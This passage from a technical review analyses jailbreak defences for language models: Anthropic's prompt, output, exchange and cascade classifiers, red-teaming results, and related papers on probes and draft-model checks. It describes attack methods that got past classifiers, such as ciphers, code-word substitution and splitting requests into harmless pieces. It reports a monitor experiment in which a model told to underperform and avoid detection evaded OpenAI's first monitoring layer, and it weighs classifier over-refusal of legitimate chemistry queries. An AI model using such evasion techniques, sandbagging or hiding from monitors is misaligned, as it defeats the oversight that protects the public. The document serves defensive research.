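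The "over 3,000 hours" of effort is the low end of an estimate that Sharma and colleagues made from usage logs and participants' own reports. They put the average at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

No participant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. At roughly the full detail of an unguarded model, no report contained more than five answers, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. A streaming classifier gives little protection if the software is slow to act on its flag. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response.

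The focus is on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In an illustrative calculation, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. With only full answers, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If 60% of the answers are full and the rest are half-detailed, the average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 is 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million. A universal jailbreak that produced full answers would raise the chance back to about 8%. The calculation probably overstates the protection because it treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker only one try at each.

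The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes its resistance to attacks less impressive. A system that refuses so much is bound to block many attacks too, and nobody could have sold it as a general chatbot. On a sample of prompts from the same test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its usual safety training, 2% with the prototype's prompt-only classifier added, 0.5% with both of the prototype's classifiers, and below 0.5% with the improved version. But the attackers had written those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the improved version.

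Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version against computer-generated attacks, some using techniques left out of its training data. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No single technique got the model to answer all ten test questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

Human attackers did better in a public challenge that Anthropic ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's report on the challenge, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on its eight questions. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did so on the sixth and seventh, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included using ciphers to get past the output-only classifier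 and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The prompt-only classifier was supposed to catch these kinds of disguise.

Another of the four came close to a universal jailbreak but had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question, which is partly why Anthropic called the case borderline. Anthropic's judges discounted harmful content the user had supplied, which neither classifier could do.

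The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have patched weaknesses it noticed. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak within the week, after automated tests had found none.

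### The price in refusals and computation

Sharma and colleagues concluded that strong protection against universal jailbreaks was compatible with practical use. Anthropic was less satisfied with the system's practicality a year later, when Cunningham and colleagues wrote that its refusals and extra computation had "limited the deployment viability". By then the company saw these as the main obstacles and thought robustness was attainable.

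The rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic says the difference was not statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic described it as a rise in refusals of harmless queries, but the sample was ordinary traffic, so some of those refusals could have been correct.

An average over all traffic also hides which users are wrongly refused most often. Among 1,000 chemistry-related prompts from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the false positive rate was 26%, against 1.5% for the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. A working chemist would therefore have seen refusals rise by far more than the 0.38-point average. Larger classifiers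 made fewer of these mistakes but would have cost more to run.

The 23.7% compute overhead is relative to running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from Anthropic's prices per token and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, assuming that the output-only classifier would read each response once, after it was complete. The classifiers added less overhead than having Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself judge each prompt and response, and they blocked more attacks.

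Nearly all of the overhead came from reading prompts. Prompts in the sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and responses about 600. Both classifiers used the same underlying model at the same price per token, so the prompt-only classifier accounted for about 97% of the added cost. By this estimate, checking responses accounted for less than one percentage point of the 23.7% overhead.

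## January 2026: one classifier for the prompt and the response together

By the end of the public challenge of February 2025, attackers had gotten past both of Anthropic's classifiers, in some cases by hiding harmful content behind ciphers or code words. Anthropic has since replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues describe in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The new classifier refused fewer ordinary requests than the old pair. It may also be harder to get past, but the published counts are only weak evidence of that.

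### Harm that neither classifier could see

Anthropic groups the attacks that still worked against the old design into two kinds. Reconstruction attacks break a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and have the model reassemble them. The prompt-only classifier receives every piece but has to infer the combined request. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer, so the output-only classifier receives text that seems to be about something else.

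An attacker can use both methods at once. The old system blocked an exchange if either classifier's score reached its threshold. With *f* for the prompt-only classifier, *g* for the output-only classifier, and *a* and *b* for their thresholds, the rule was:

block if *f*(*p*) ≥ *a* or *g*(*r*) ≥ *b*.

This rule can't isolate harm that depends on how the prompt and the response fit together. Consider three exchanges:

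| Exchange | Prompt | Response | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An ordinary question | An innocent-looking text | No |
| B | Instructions that set up a code | The same text as in A, which now has a hidden meaning | Yes |
| C | The same instructions as in B | A different text, harmless even when decoded | No |

The output-only classifier must give A and B the same score because their responses are identical, and the prompt-only classifier must give B and C the same score because their prompts are identical. The two classifiers can therefore block B only by also blocking A or C. Anthropic chose to block C when it trained the prompt-only classifier to reject codes on any topic. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the response can score all three exchanges differently.

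A single exchange classifier also has only one threshold to set, whereas separate prompt and response classifiers have two that must be set together, because false positives from either count toward the same limits. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false positives under fixed limits. Setting the prompt classifier to flag more could therefore mean setting the response classifier to flag less.

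### What a disguise costs the attacker

Having to decode a scrambled question or write the answer in code makes a model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. Under two attacks of the kinds that beat the old classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%.

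Random guessing among the test's four options would score 25%. One attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half. This loss of accuracy gives developers some protection, because a novice who gets a mix of right and wrong instructions usually can't tell which are which.

However, this protection varies between attacks. Anthropic calls the variation concerning because it suggests that attackers could find new methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Attackers can also wait for a better model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. On average, the jailbreaks lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, by 33.1% of its normal level. They lowered the score of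 Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by only 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at that setting outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five question sets.

The relative loss also depended on the type of question. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. The GPQA result for Opus 4 may therefore overstate the loss for an attacker who mainly needs facts. It may understate the loss for an attacker who wants the model to carry out a long task by itself, since a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average in a preliminary experiment with such tasks.

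These figures probably make jailbroken models look a little more capable than they would be for an attacker. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each combination of jailbreak and test, which an attacker without an answer key couldn't do. They also used harmless questions and assumed that the losses would carry over to harmful ones. Most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes many attacks that would fail in practice. But Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its score under the attack that best evaded those classifiers. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when arguing that it is safe to release.

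### Scoring an exchange as it grows

The exchange classifier checks a conversation several times:

1. It reads the prompt and scores it. If the score reaches the threshold, the system can refuse before the model answers.
2. The model starts writing. After a batch of tokens, the classifier reads the prompt together with the response so far and gives a new score.
3. If the new score reaches the threshold, the system stops the response. Otherwise the model writes another batch, and the classifier scores the longer text.

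Rereading everything at each check would take a lot of computation. In the 2025 cost estimate, the average prompt was 19,300 tokens and the average response was 600. If the classifier read that prompt once, then reread it with the response so far after every 100 response tokens, it would process about 137,000 tokens in total. Prompt caching stores the classifier's calculations for text it has already read, so each check processes only the new tokens and the total falls to about 19,900.

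The old pair of classifiers would also have read about 19,900 tokens, since one read the prompt and the other read the response. Yet the exchange classifier used about 50% more computation. If the underlying models were of similar size, something other than the number of new tokens must explain the difference. A likely reason is that the exchange classifier has to consult its stored calculations for the whole prompt each time it processes a new piece of the response.

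Batches also add a delay, which the old output-only classifier avoided by scoring every token. If the product shows text as soon as the model writes it, a user could read almost a full batch of harmful text before the next check. If the product holds each batch until the classifier has scored it, the response arrives in bursts. Smaller batches reduce both problems but require more checks. The 128-token bug in the 2025 red-teaming showed how much even a short delay can matter.

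For its first exchange classifier, Anthropic reused its prompt-only classifier and gave it the response as well, without training it on exchanges. A prompt contains the earlier turns of a conversation, including the model's previous answers, so the classifier had probably seen many texts in which a user and a model took turns. Its training had also taught it to recognize attempts to set up a code, information that the output-only classifier lacked.

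Seeing the key to a code helps a classifier only if it can apply the key. A developer will usually want a classifier that is smaller and cheaper than the model it guards, and a smaller model may not be able to follow the same code. When Zhu and colleagues examined the models' answers under attack, they found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because a classifier doesn't have to decode every word to find an exchange suspicious. But Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger versions of the older classifiers caught more attacks, comparing five sizes trained on the same amount of data and set to the same false positive rate.

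### Reading the prompt without subtracting it

The exchange classifier uses the prompt to interpret the response. To measure added harmful content, it would also have to exclude from its score any harmful content that was already in the prompt, and the published account of its training describes nothing that would teach it to do this.

Anthropic trained the reused classifier to recognize harmful requests and attempts to disguise them. A harmful request stays in the text however the model responds, so it may keep the score high even when the model refuses. The later exchange classifiers learned from complete exchanges, but each label covers the whole exchange and doesn't record whether the user or the model wrote the harmful part.

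The order of the checks creates a further difficulty. Suppose a user pastes in a restricted procedure and asks for a translation. If the prompt's score reaches the threshold, the system refuses before there is a response to compare with the prompt. However accurate the classifier, it could compare the two texts only if the developer let the model start answering prompts that contain dangerous text.

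*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives an example of how a classifier can read both the prompt and the response and still ignore the response. HaloGuard, a small open model from Astroware AI, reads a prompt and scores each token of the response. In the first round of training, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could do well on that data by judging the prompt and predicting what sort of answer would follow.

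Lenin and colleagues tested whether HaloGuard had learned this shortcut by giving it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. If that means classifying both responses correctly, random guessing would score 25%, and a classifier that looked only at the prompt would score 0%, because it would give both responses the same verdict. HaloGuard's score falls between the two, and Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was judging the prompt rather than the response.

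Lenin and colleagues then trained the classifier on another 106,043 responses, based on its own mistakes. About half of the unsafe responses began harmlessly and became dangerous partway through, so the classifier could no longer rely on the prompt and the opening words. The released model is an average of the versions before and after this training. Its average F1 score on six English tests was 83.6, up from 72.8, and it raised 38% fewer false alarms.

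The 13.9% comes from the company's own tests of HaloGuard, which is far smaller than Anthropic's classifiers, so we can't infer from it how often Anthropic's classifier makes the same mistake. But the result does show that a developer can't assume a classifier uses the response just because the response is in its input. The repaired version still doesn't measure added harm, because its labels depend on what the response contains. A faithful translation of a poison recipe should therefore still count as unsafe.

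### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic had people attack both designs, using a set of eight harmful questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They also report how each system behaved on real traffic:

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
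|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| Production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Computation, with the old design as 100 | 100 | 150 |

The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by 53%, which is presumably the basis for Anthropic's claim that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". But the new rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the apparent improvement is a difference of about two vulnerabilities.

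A simple test shows how easily chance could produce that difference. Suppose the designs were equally hard to beat and every query had the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in its campaign. The probability that two or fewer would do so is

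P(*X* ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15(0.245)(0.755)¹⁴ + 105(0.245)²(0.755)¹³ ≈ 0.25.

If the new design were no better, Anthropic would still have had about a one-in-four chance of a result at least this favorable. Researchers commonly ask for a probability below 0.05. With this many queries, the exchange classifier could have met that standard only if attackers had found no vulnerabilities. If both campaigns had been four times as large, with the same rates, the probability would have fallen to about 0.03.

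A 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from about one twentieth to about twice the old rate, so the counts are compatible with a large improvement, no improvement, or a classifier that is easier to beat.

Even this calculation probably gives the counts too much weight, because red-teaming queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and several people may try the same idea once it starts to work. The number of separate ideas would better measure how much testing each system received, and it must be much smaller than the number of queries.

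The query count adds some further uncertainty because it depends on the classifier under test. To exclude people using the program for free access to the model, Cunningham and colleagues counted only the queries of participants whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. If the exchange classifier refused fewer harmless requests, more participants might have fallen below 5%, which would have lowered the count and raised the apparent rate of vulnerabilities. This would make the new design look worse than it was, though probably not by much.

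The classifiers also protected different models. A model with better safety training might refuse attacks that the classifier missed, which would make the classifier look stronger than it was. Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier, and Sharma and colleagues' experiment on prompts from the 2025 red-teaming supports this. Safety training lowered the attacks' success rate only from about 16% to 14%, and adding the prompt-only classifier then cut it to 2%.

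However, attacks succeeded only 16% of the time even against the model without safety training, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Those prompts could not have produced the dangerous answer from any model, so they are of little use for measuring the effect of safety training.

The experiment also doesn't address differences in capability between models. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model loses less capability when it has to disguise its answers. An attack that gets past the classifier might therefore get enough detail from a strong model to count as high-risk, but not from a weak one. Replacing the guarded model could raise or lower the number of vulnerabilities, even with the same classifier.

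There are still reasons to think the exchange classifier was an improvement. It has information that the old classifiers lacked and that is relevant to attacks that had already succeeded. Anthropic's later designs, which also read both sides of the exchange, had low vulnerability rates as well. These reasons support the new design more strongly than the comparison of 13 vulnerabilities with two does.

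The fall in refusals is more convincing, because it comes from ordinary traffic and not from a handful of successful attacks. The old design refused about 730 of every million production queries, and the new one refused about 380. Anthropic measured each rate in the first week after deploying that design, so differences in users or models could explain part of the change. Some of the refusals must also have been correct. But a classifier should refuse less often if it can wait to see how the model responds to a suspicious prompt, which it can do when the prompt alone doesn't reach the threshold.

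The new classifier's main drawback was the computation it required. If the old design still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 estimate, a 50% increase would bring that overhead to about 36%. Most of this computation went to harmless exchanges, so Anthropic next tried sending the classifier only suspicious ones, and later used the guarded model's own activations to identify them.

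## 2025 and 2026: sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

A cascade runs two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. It escalates the suspicious ones to the second, which uses more compute and determines whether to block them. If the second classifier doesn't flag the exchange, the user gets the response as usual, perhaps after a short delay.

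### Why the first stage can raise so many false alarms

The first stage of a cascade can have a much lower threshold than a classifier that blocks exchanges by itself, because a false alarm makes the developer pay to run a second classifier instead of immediately giving a harmless user a refusal.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and the first stage flags 99% of the harmful exchanges and 10% of the harmless ones. It then escalates about 100,000 exchanges, of which only about one in 1,000 is harmful, so it would be useless as the only safeguard. Suppose also that the second stage, if it read every exchange, would flag 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the harmless ones. It would then wrongly block about 500 exchanges by itself. The cascade can't wrongly block more than that, because the second stage can only block exchanges that the first stage escalates.

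The same rule limits recall. The system blocks a harmful exchange only if both stages flag it, so

recall = P(first flags | harmful) × P(second flags | harmful, first flagged).

Here the first stage misses one harmful exchange and the second would miss five. The cascade catches 95 if the first stage's miss is among those five and 94 if it isn't. It can never catch more than the weaker stage does, and an attacker has to fool only one stage. The first stage uses less compute and is probably the easier target, which is another reason to give it a low threshold.

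If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange, and *e* is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates, the expected cost per exchange is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

The next table gives this cost as a fraction of running the second stage on everything.

| Cost of first stage, relative to second | 5% escalated | 10% escalated | 30% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
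| One tenth | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Almost nothing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Some cascades let an early stage both block clearly harmful text and allow clearly harmless text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, a prompt filter with three stages: a list of suspicious text patterns, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a larger model that needs a graphics processor. A stage escalates a prompt only when its confidence is within 0.15 of its decision boundary. With a boundary of 0.5, the small classifier would block a prompt it scored at 0.9, allow one at 0.1 and escalate one at 0.6. Narrowing the band reduces calls to the third stage but lets more harmful prompts through. When the small classifier confidently flags a harmless prompt, the prompt is refused without being checked by the larger model, so the small classifier has to be more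 precise than the first stage of a cascade that only escalates.

### Anthropic's two stages

Anthropic built its cascade from two exchange classifiers. The first was an internal model with about a third of the size and cost of the second, a further-trained Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations on its own. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their red-teaming data, and as a result it sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

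If we set the second stage's compute to 1, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier, but most of that reduction came from changes other than adding a first stage. The updated second-stage classifier would have needed only a third of the old one's compute on its own. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign of how much it mattered to optimize the software around the classifiers. Adding the first stage reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

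The simple formula predicts a factor of 2.3 for the first stage and about 6.9 overall. Rounding could explain most of the gap between this prediction and the reported saving. If the updated classifier reduced compute by a factor of 2.5, which also rounds to three, the prediction falls to 5.8. Another possible explanation is that suspicious exchanges are longer than average, so 10% of exchanges require more than 10% of the compute. But then the first stage's share of the compute should have been lower than 77%, unless that figure also came from the formula.

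The cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the original pair of classifiers. If that pair still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 estimate, the cascade would add about 6.6%.

Halving the share of exchanges escalated would reduce total compute only from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the first stage's compute would reduce the total to 0.27. Anthropic therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which reuses the guarded model's activations and needs almost no extra compute.

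The cascade used less compute without increasing refusals. It refused 0.036% of production queries, compared with 0.038% for the single exchange classifier. The first stage escalated 10% of traffic, so the second stage refused about one in 280 of the exchanges it received.

A cascade could also reduce the compute needed to measure added harm, because a second stage that compares the response with the prompt would run only on escalated exchanges. If a user asks for a translation of a poison recipe, the first stage can flag the exchange because it contains the recipe, and the second stage could then release a faithful translation. Anthropic's second stage doesn't appear to make this comparison, since its training labels cover whole exchanges.

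### How well the cheaper system held up

Red-teamers made 569,000 queries to the cascade and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, or 0.88 per 100,000 queries. The single exchange classifier had the same rate, based on two vulnerabilities. These counts are too small to establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the cascade was about as robust as the single classifier. A 95% confidence interval for the cascade runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries, which includes the original pair of classifiers' rate of 1.87. If the cascade and the original pair were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the cascade would occur about 11% of the time.

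Both systems guarded Claude Opus 4, so a difference between models can't explain the difference in results. But Anthropic changed the test between the two evaluations. It replaced four of the eight target questions, gave participants the old questions and their grading rubrics for practice, and raised the top reward to $35,000 while paying less for attacks that answered only a few questions. These changes probably helped participants find serious attacks, so the cascade may have faced a harder test. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which could have encouraged them to send more queries per idea. That would lower the rate of vulnerabilities per query without making the system any safer.

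The average time to find a high-risk vulnerability was 33 hours, shorter than for the single exchange classifier. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is stronger evidence about what a determined attacker can do than the bounty results, because it shows that universal jailbreaks exist.

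### Sorting by topic first

According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's cascade for dangerous biology starts with a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology at all. Only content that does goes on to a check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

A topic is easier to recognize than an intention. An attacker who poses as a vaccine researcher is still writing about biology, so the pretense doesn't get the exchange past a first stage that filters by topic, but replacing every biological term with a cooking term might. The compute a topic filter saves depends heavily on the users. If 3% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology, the expensive classifier runs on few exchanges. At a biotechnology company, it would run on nearly all of them, and the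 cascade would use slightly more compute than the expensive classifier alone.

OpenAI also uses two layers to monitor its models for misaligned behavior, meaning actions against the developer's or user's wishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the first layer is supposed to have higher recall than the second, as in any such cascade. It also reports an experiment in which the first layer performed poorly. OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose in two tests, removed those instructions from the record, and checked whether the first layer flagged what remained. The layer's recall was close to zero on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and below 50% on a coding benchmark, where it fell to 2.1% when OpenAI had also told the model to avoid detection.

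These tests show that a low threshold can't make up for a first stage that responds to the wrong signs. If the second layer receives only what the first one flags, even a very capable second layer had almost no chance of catching the model in the multiple-choice test. The tests concern deliberate underperformance, so they don't measure how well OpenAI detects dangerous biology.

### A nearly free gate for Llama Guard

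The first stage in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses statistics that the guarded model already produces. The paper targets jailbreaks in which an attacker uses a computer search to find text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request.

As a model reads a prompt, it assigns probabilities to each possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain it is. The detector takes the typical level and spread of entropy from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. It then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as a number of spreads above or below that level, *Z*ₜ, and keeps a running total that can't go below zero:

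*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ).

If the threshold is 3, a brief spike of 2.0 followed by −0.8, −0.9 and −0.5 produces totals of 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and 0, so the detector doesn't trigger. Five consecutive tokens at 0.8 bring the total to 4.0, which triggers the detector even though no single token was as unusual as the spike. Suffixes found by search tend to produce this sustained rise, even when the text reads fluently.

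Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector as a gate for Llama Guard on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks. Llama Guard, which took about half a second per prompt, ran only when the detector's highest total reached a threshold. The threshold with the best F1 score avoided 22.3% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7% of the calls to the second. A higher threshold with the same F1 to two decimal places avoided 42.2% and 33.8%. At that higher threshold, the first version's F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.81 without the gate.

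Even at the higher setting, the first version of Llama Guard had to classify about 58% of the prompts, although only 4% were attacks. By the cost formula, a first stage that uses no compute but escalates 58% of traffic results in more total compute than Anthropic's, which uses a third as much compute as the second stage but escalates only 10%. The comparison is a little unfair because Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately filled their stream with odd-looking harmless prompts, so ordinary traffic might trigger the gate less often.

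A more serious limitation is that a harmful request without a suffix has about the same entropy as a harmless one, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues observe. The gate would therefore tend to pass a plainly worded request for a poison recipe without calling Llama Guard, which might well have caught it. The gate also checks only the prompt, so it would pass a vague question that draws a working procedure from the model. A developer could use the gate to decide when to run an additional check for suffix attacks, but not as the only trigger for a general safety classifier.

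### Checking a rough draft before the real answer

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, try to get some of the benefit of checking the response without running the main model. Their method has four steps:

1. A very small model, with 125 or 135 million parameters, writes 20 draft responses to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2 reads each draft together with the prompt and labels it safe or unsafe.
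3. If more than 15% of the drafts count as unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses.
4. Otherwise the main model answers, and nothing checks its response.

The method relies on some of the jailbreaks that work on a large model also working on a small one. Up to 88% of successful jailbreaks made with the GCG attack method carried over to a small model, but for another method, AutoDAN, the highest figure was 53% and most were below 20%. Cai and colleagues argue that partial transfer is enough, because harmless prompts almost never lead the small models to write anything unsafe.

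With the better of the two draft models, the method cut the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG and under 8% for AutoDAN. Compared with Llama Guard 2 reading the main model's actual response, the average reduction was 17.38%, with a standard deviation of 44.65%. Using the drafts therefore caught more attacks on average than using the actual response, but probably fewer in some settings.

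Stopping an AutoDAN attack on Llama 3 70B took under a second, compared with 101.6 seconds when Llama Guard ran after the full response. This measure includes only attacks that the system caught. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, and for those prompts the main model still has to write its answer, so the drafts add to the response time. Cai and colleagues found that the increase was only 0.59%. That figure understates the extra computation, because a graphics processor can handle the drafts in parallel. Llama Guard 2, which has eight billion parameters, still has to process 20 exchanges for every prompt.

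Every version that used Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless prompts, which would mean 20,000 wrongful refusals per million. Anthropic's cascade refused 360 of every million production queries, including those it was right to refuse. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different prompts, but a developer would need a false positive rate far below 2% before letting the draft check refuse requests by itself.

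Drafts are also a poor guide to added harm, because they can show that a prompt tends to draw unsafe text but not what the main model would contribute. A model with 125 million parameters is unlikely to produce a working synthesis procedure or follow a complicated cipher. The more capable the main model is than the draft model, the more it can add that no draft would reveal. The main models in the experiments were Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 72B and Phi-3 medium, all much weaker than current models.

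### Does the expensive stage need to reason?

Some recent classifiers write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them slow. A developer might reasonably save such a classifier for the second stage of a cascade. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tests whether the reasoning improves the verdict.

Na's classifier, ResponseGuard, has two billion parameters and reads the user's request, the response and any image in a single pass. It compresses them into one list of numbers, compares that list with learned examples of safe and harmful content, and returns a probability that the response is harmful. Na compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a three-billion-parameter classifier that reasons before classifying. Both learned from the same 123,093 examples, but ResponseGuard's training left out the reasoning. The table gives their F1 scores.

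| Test | ResponseGuard, no reasoning | GuardReasoner-VL, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses: Safe RLHF | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| Responses: BeaverTails | 86.3 | 85.2 |
| Responses: HarmBench | 83.4 | 85.8 |
| Responses: XSTest | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Responses: WildGuard | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| Responses with images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| **All responses, weighted by test size** | **77.31** | **76.56** |
| **All prompts, weighted by test size** | **75.91** | **78.71** |

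ResponseGuard's lead on responses depends on how much weight each text set gets. It beat the reasoning classifier on the two largest text sets, which hold about two thirds of the text examples, but lost on the three smaller ones. If each of the five text sets counts equally, the two classifiers tie at 81.3. A variant of GuardReasoner-VL with shorter reasoning also beat ResponseGuard on responses with images, by 72.01 to 71.60.

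The reasoning classifier had a clearer advantage on prompts, mostly because of images. It scored 70.93 on a set of harmful images, and ResponseGuard scored 65.52. The gap on text prompts was less than one point. Na suspects that both classifiers have trouble recognizing what is in an image, and that reasoning isn't the main cause of the difference, but did not test this directly.

Even if the two classifiers performed equally well, ResponseGuard would be the better choice for checking responses, because it took 68 milliseconds per verdict and the reasoning classifier took about 10 seconds. Na also generated the reasoning repeatedly for the same inputs and found that the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases. This suggests that the verdict was usually determined before the classifier wrote any reasoning. But the two classifiers use different underlying models, so comparing them can't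 isolate the effect of reasoning.

The reasoning classifier was also poorly suited to a cascade because 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold had little effect. When Na required a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores were more evenly spread and tracked its accuracy well, so a developer could use them to decide which cases to escalate. When Na set aside the half of cases in which ResponseGuard was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

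Na suggests running a classifier like ResponseGuard on every response and sending the uncertain cases to a slower classifier or a person. ResponseGuard can also check a response after each sentence. In that mode, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. In a cascade, each interruption could pause the answer for a second check instead of causing a refusal. If the reasoning classifier did that check, though, more than a quarter of the harmless answers in Na's test would have paused partway through for about 10 seconds.

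## 2025 and 2026: detectors that reuse the model's own activations

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about 77% of the computation because it had to process every exchange itself. The guarded model has already processed the same text to answer, so a detector that starts from its internal calculations can avoid nearly all of that computation.

### What a probe reads

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which represents the token in its context as a list of numbers called activations. In a large model, each list contains several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To train a probe, a developer collects activations from labeled examples and, without changing the guarded model, adjusts the probe's weights until the probabilities match the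 labels as closely as possible.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models, and that just 100 labeled examples of each kind were enough to fit the probe.

A probe that runs only on response tokens still has information about the prompt, because the model's layers draw on all the earlier text, both prompt and response, when computing each token's activations. In an example from *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the detector marked "steal" as risky in a user's prompt but not in the response, where it followed "not permissible to".

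Reusing the model's activations could help detect disguised answers. To write "food flavorings" in place of a chemical's name, the guarded model has to keep track of which chemical the phrase stands for, so its activations may represent the hidden meaning. A smaller, separate classifier might not be able to work out that meaning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Youstra and others as evidence that probes defend better than language models against attacks that use ciphers.

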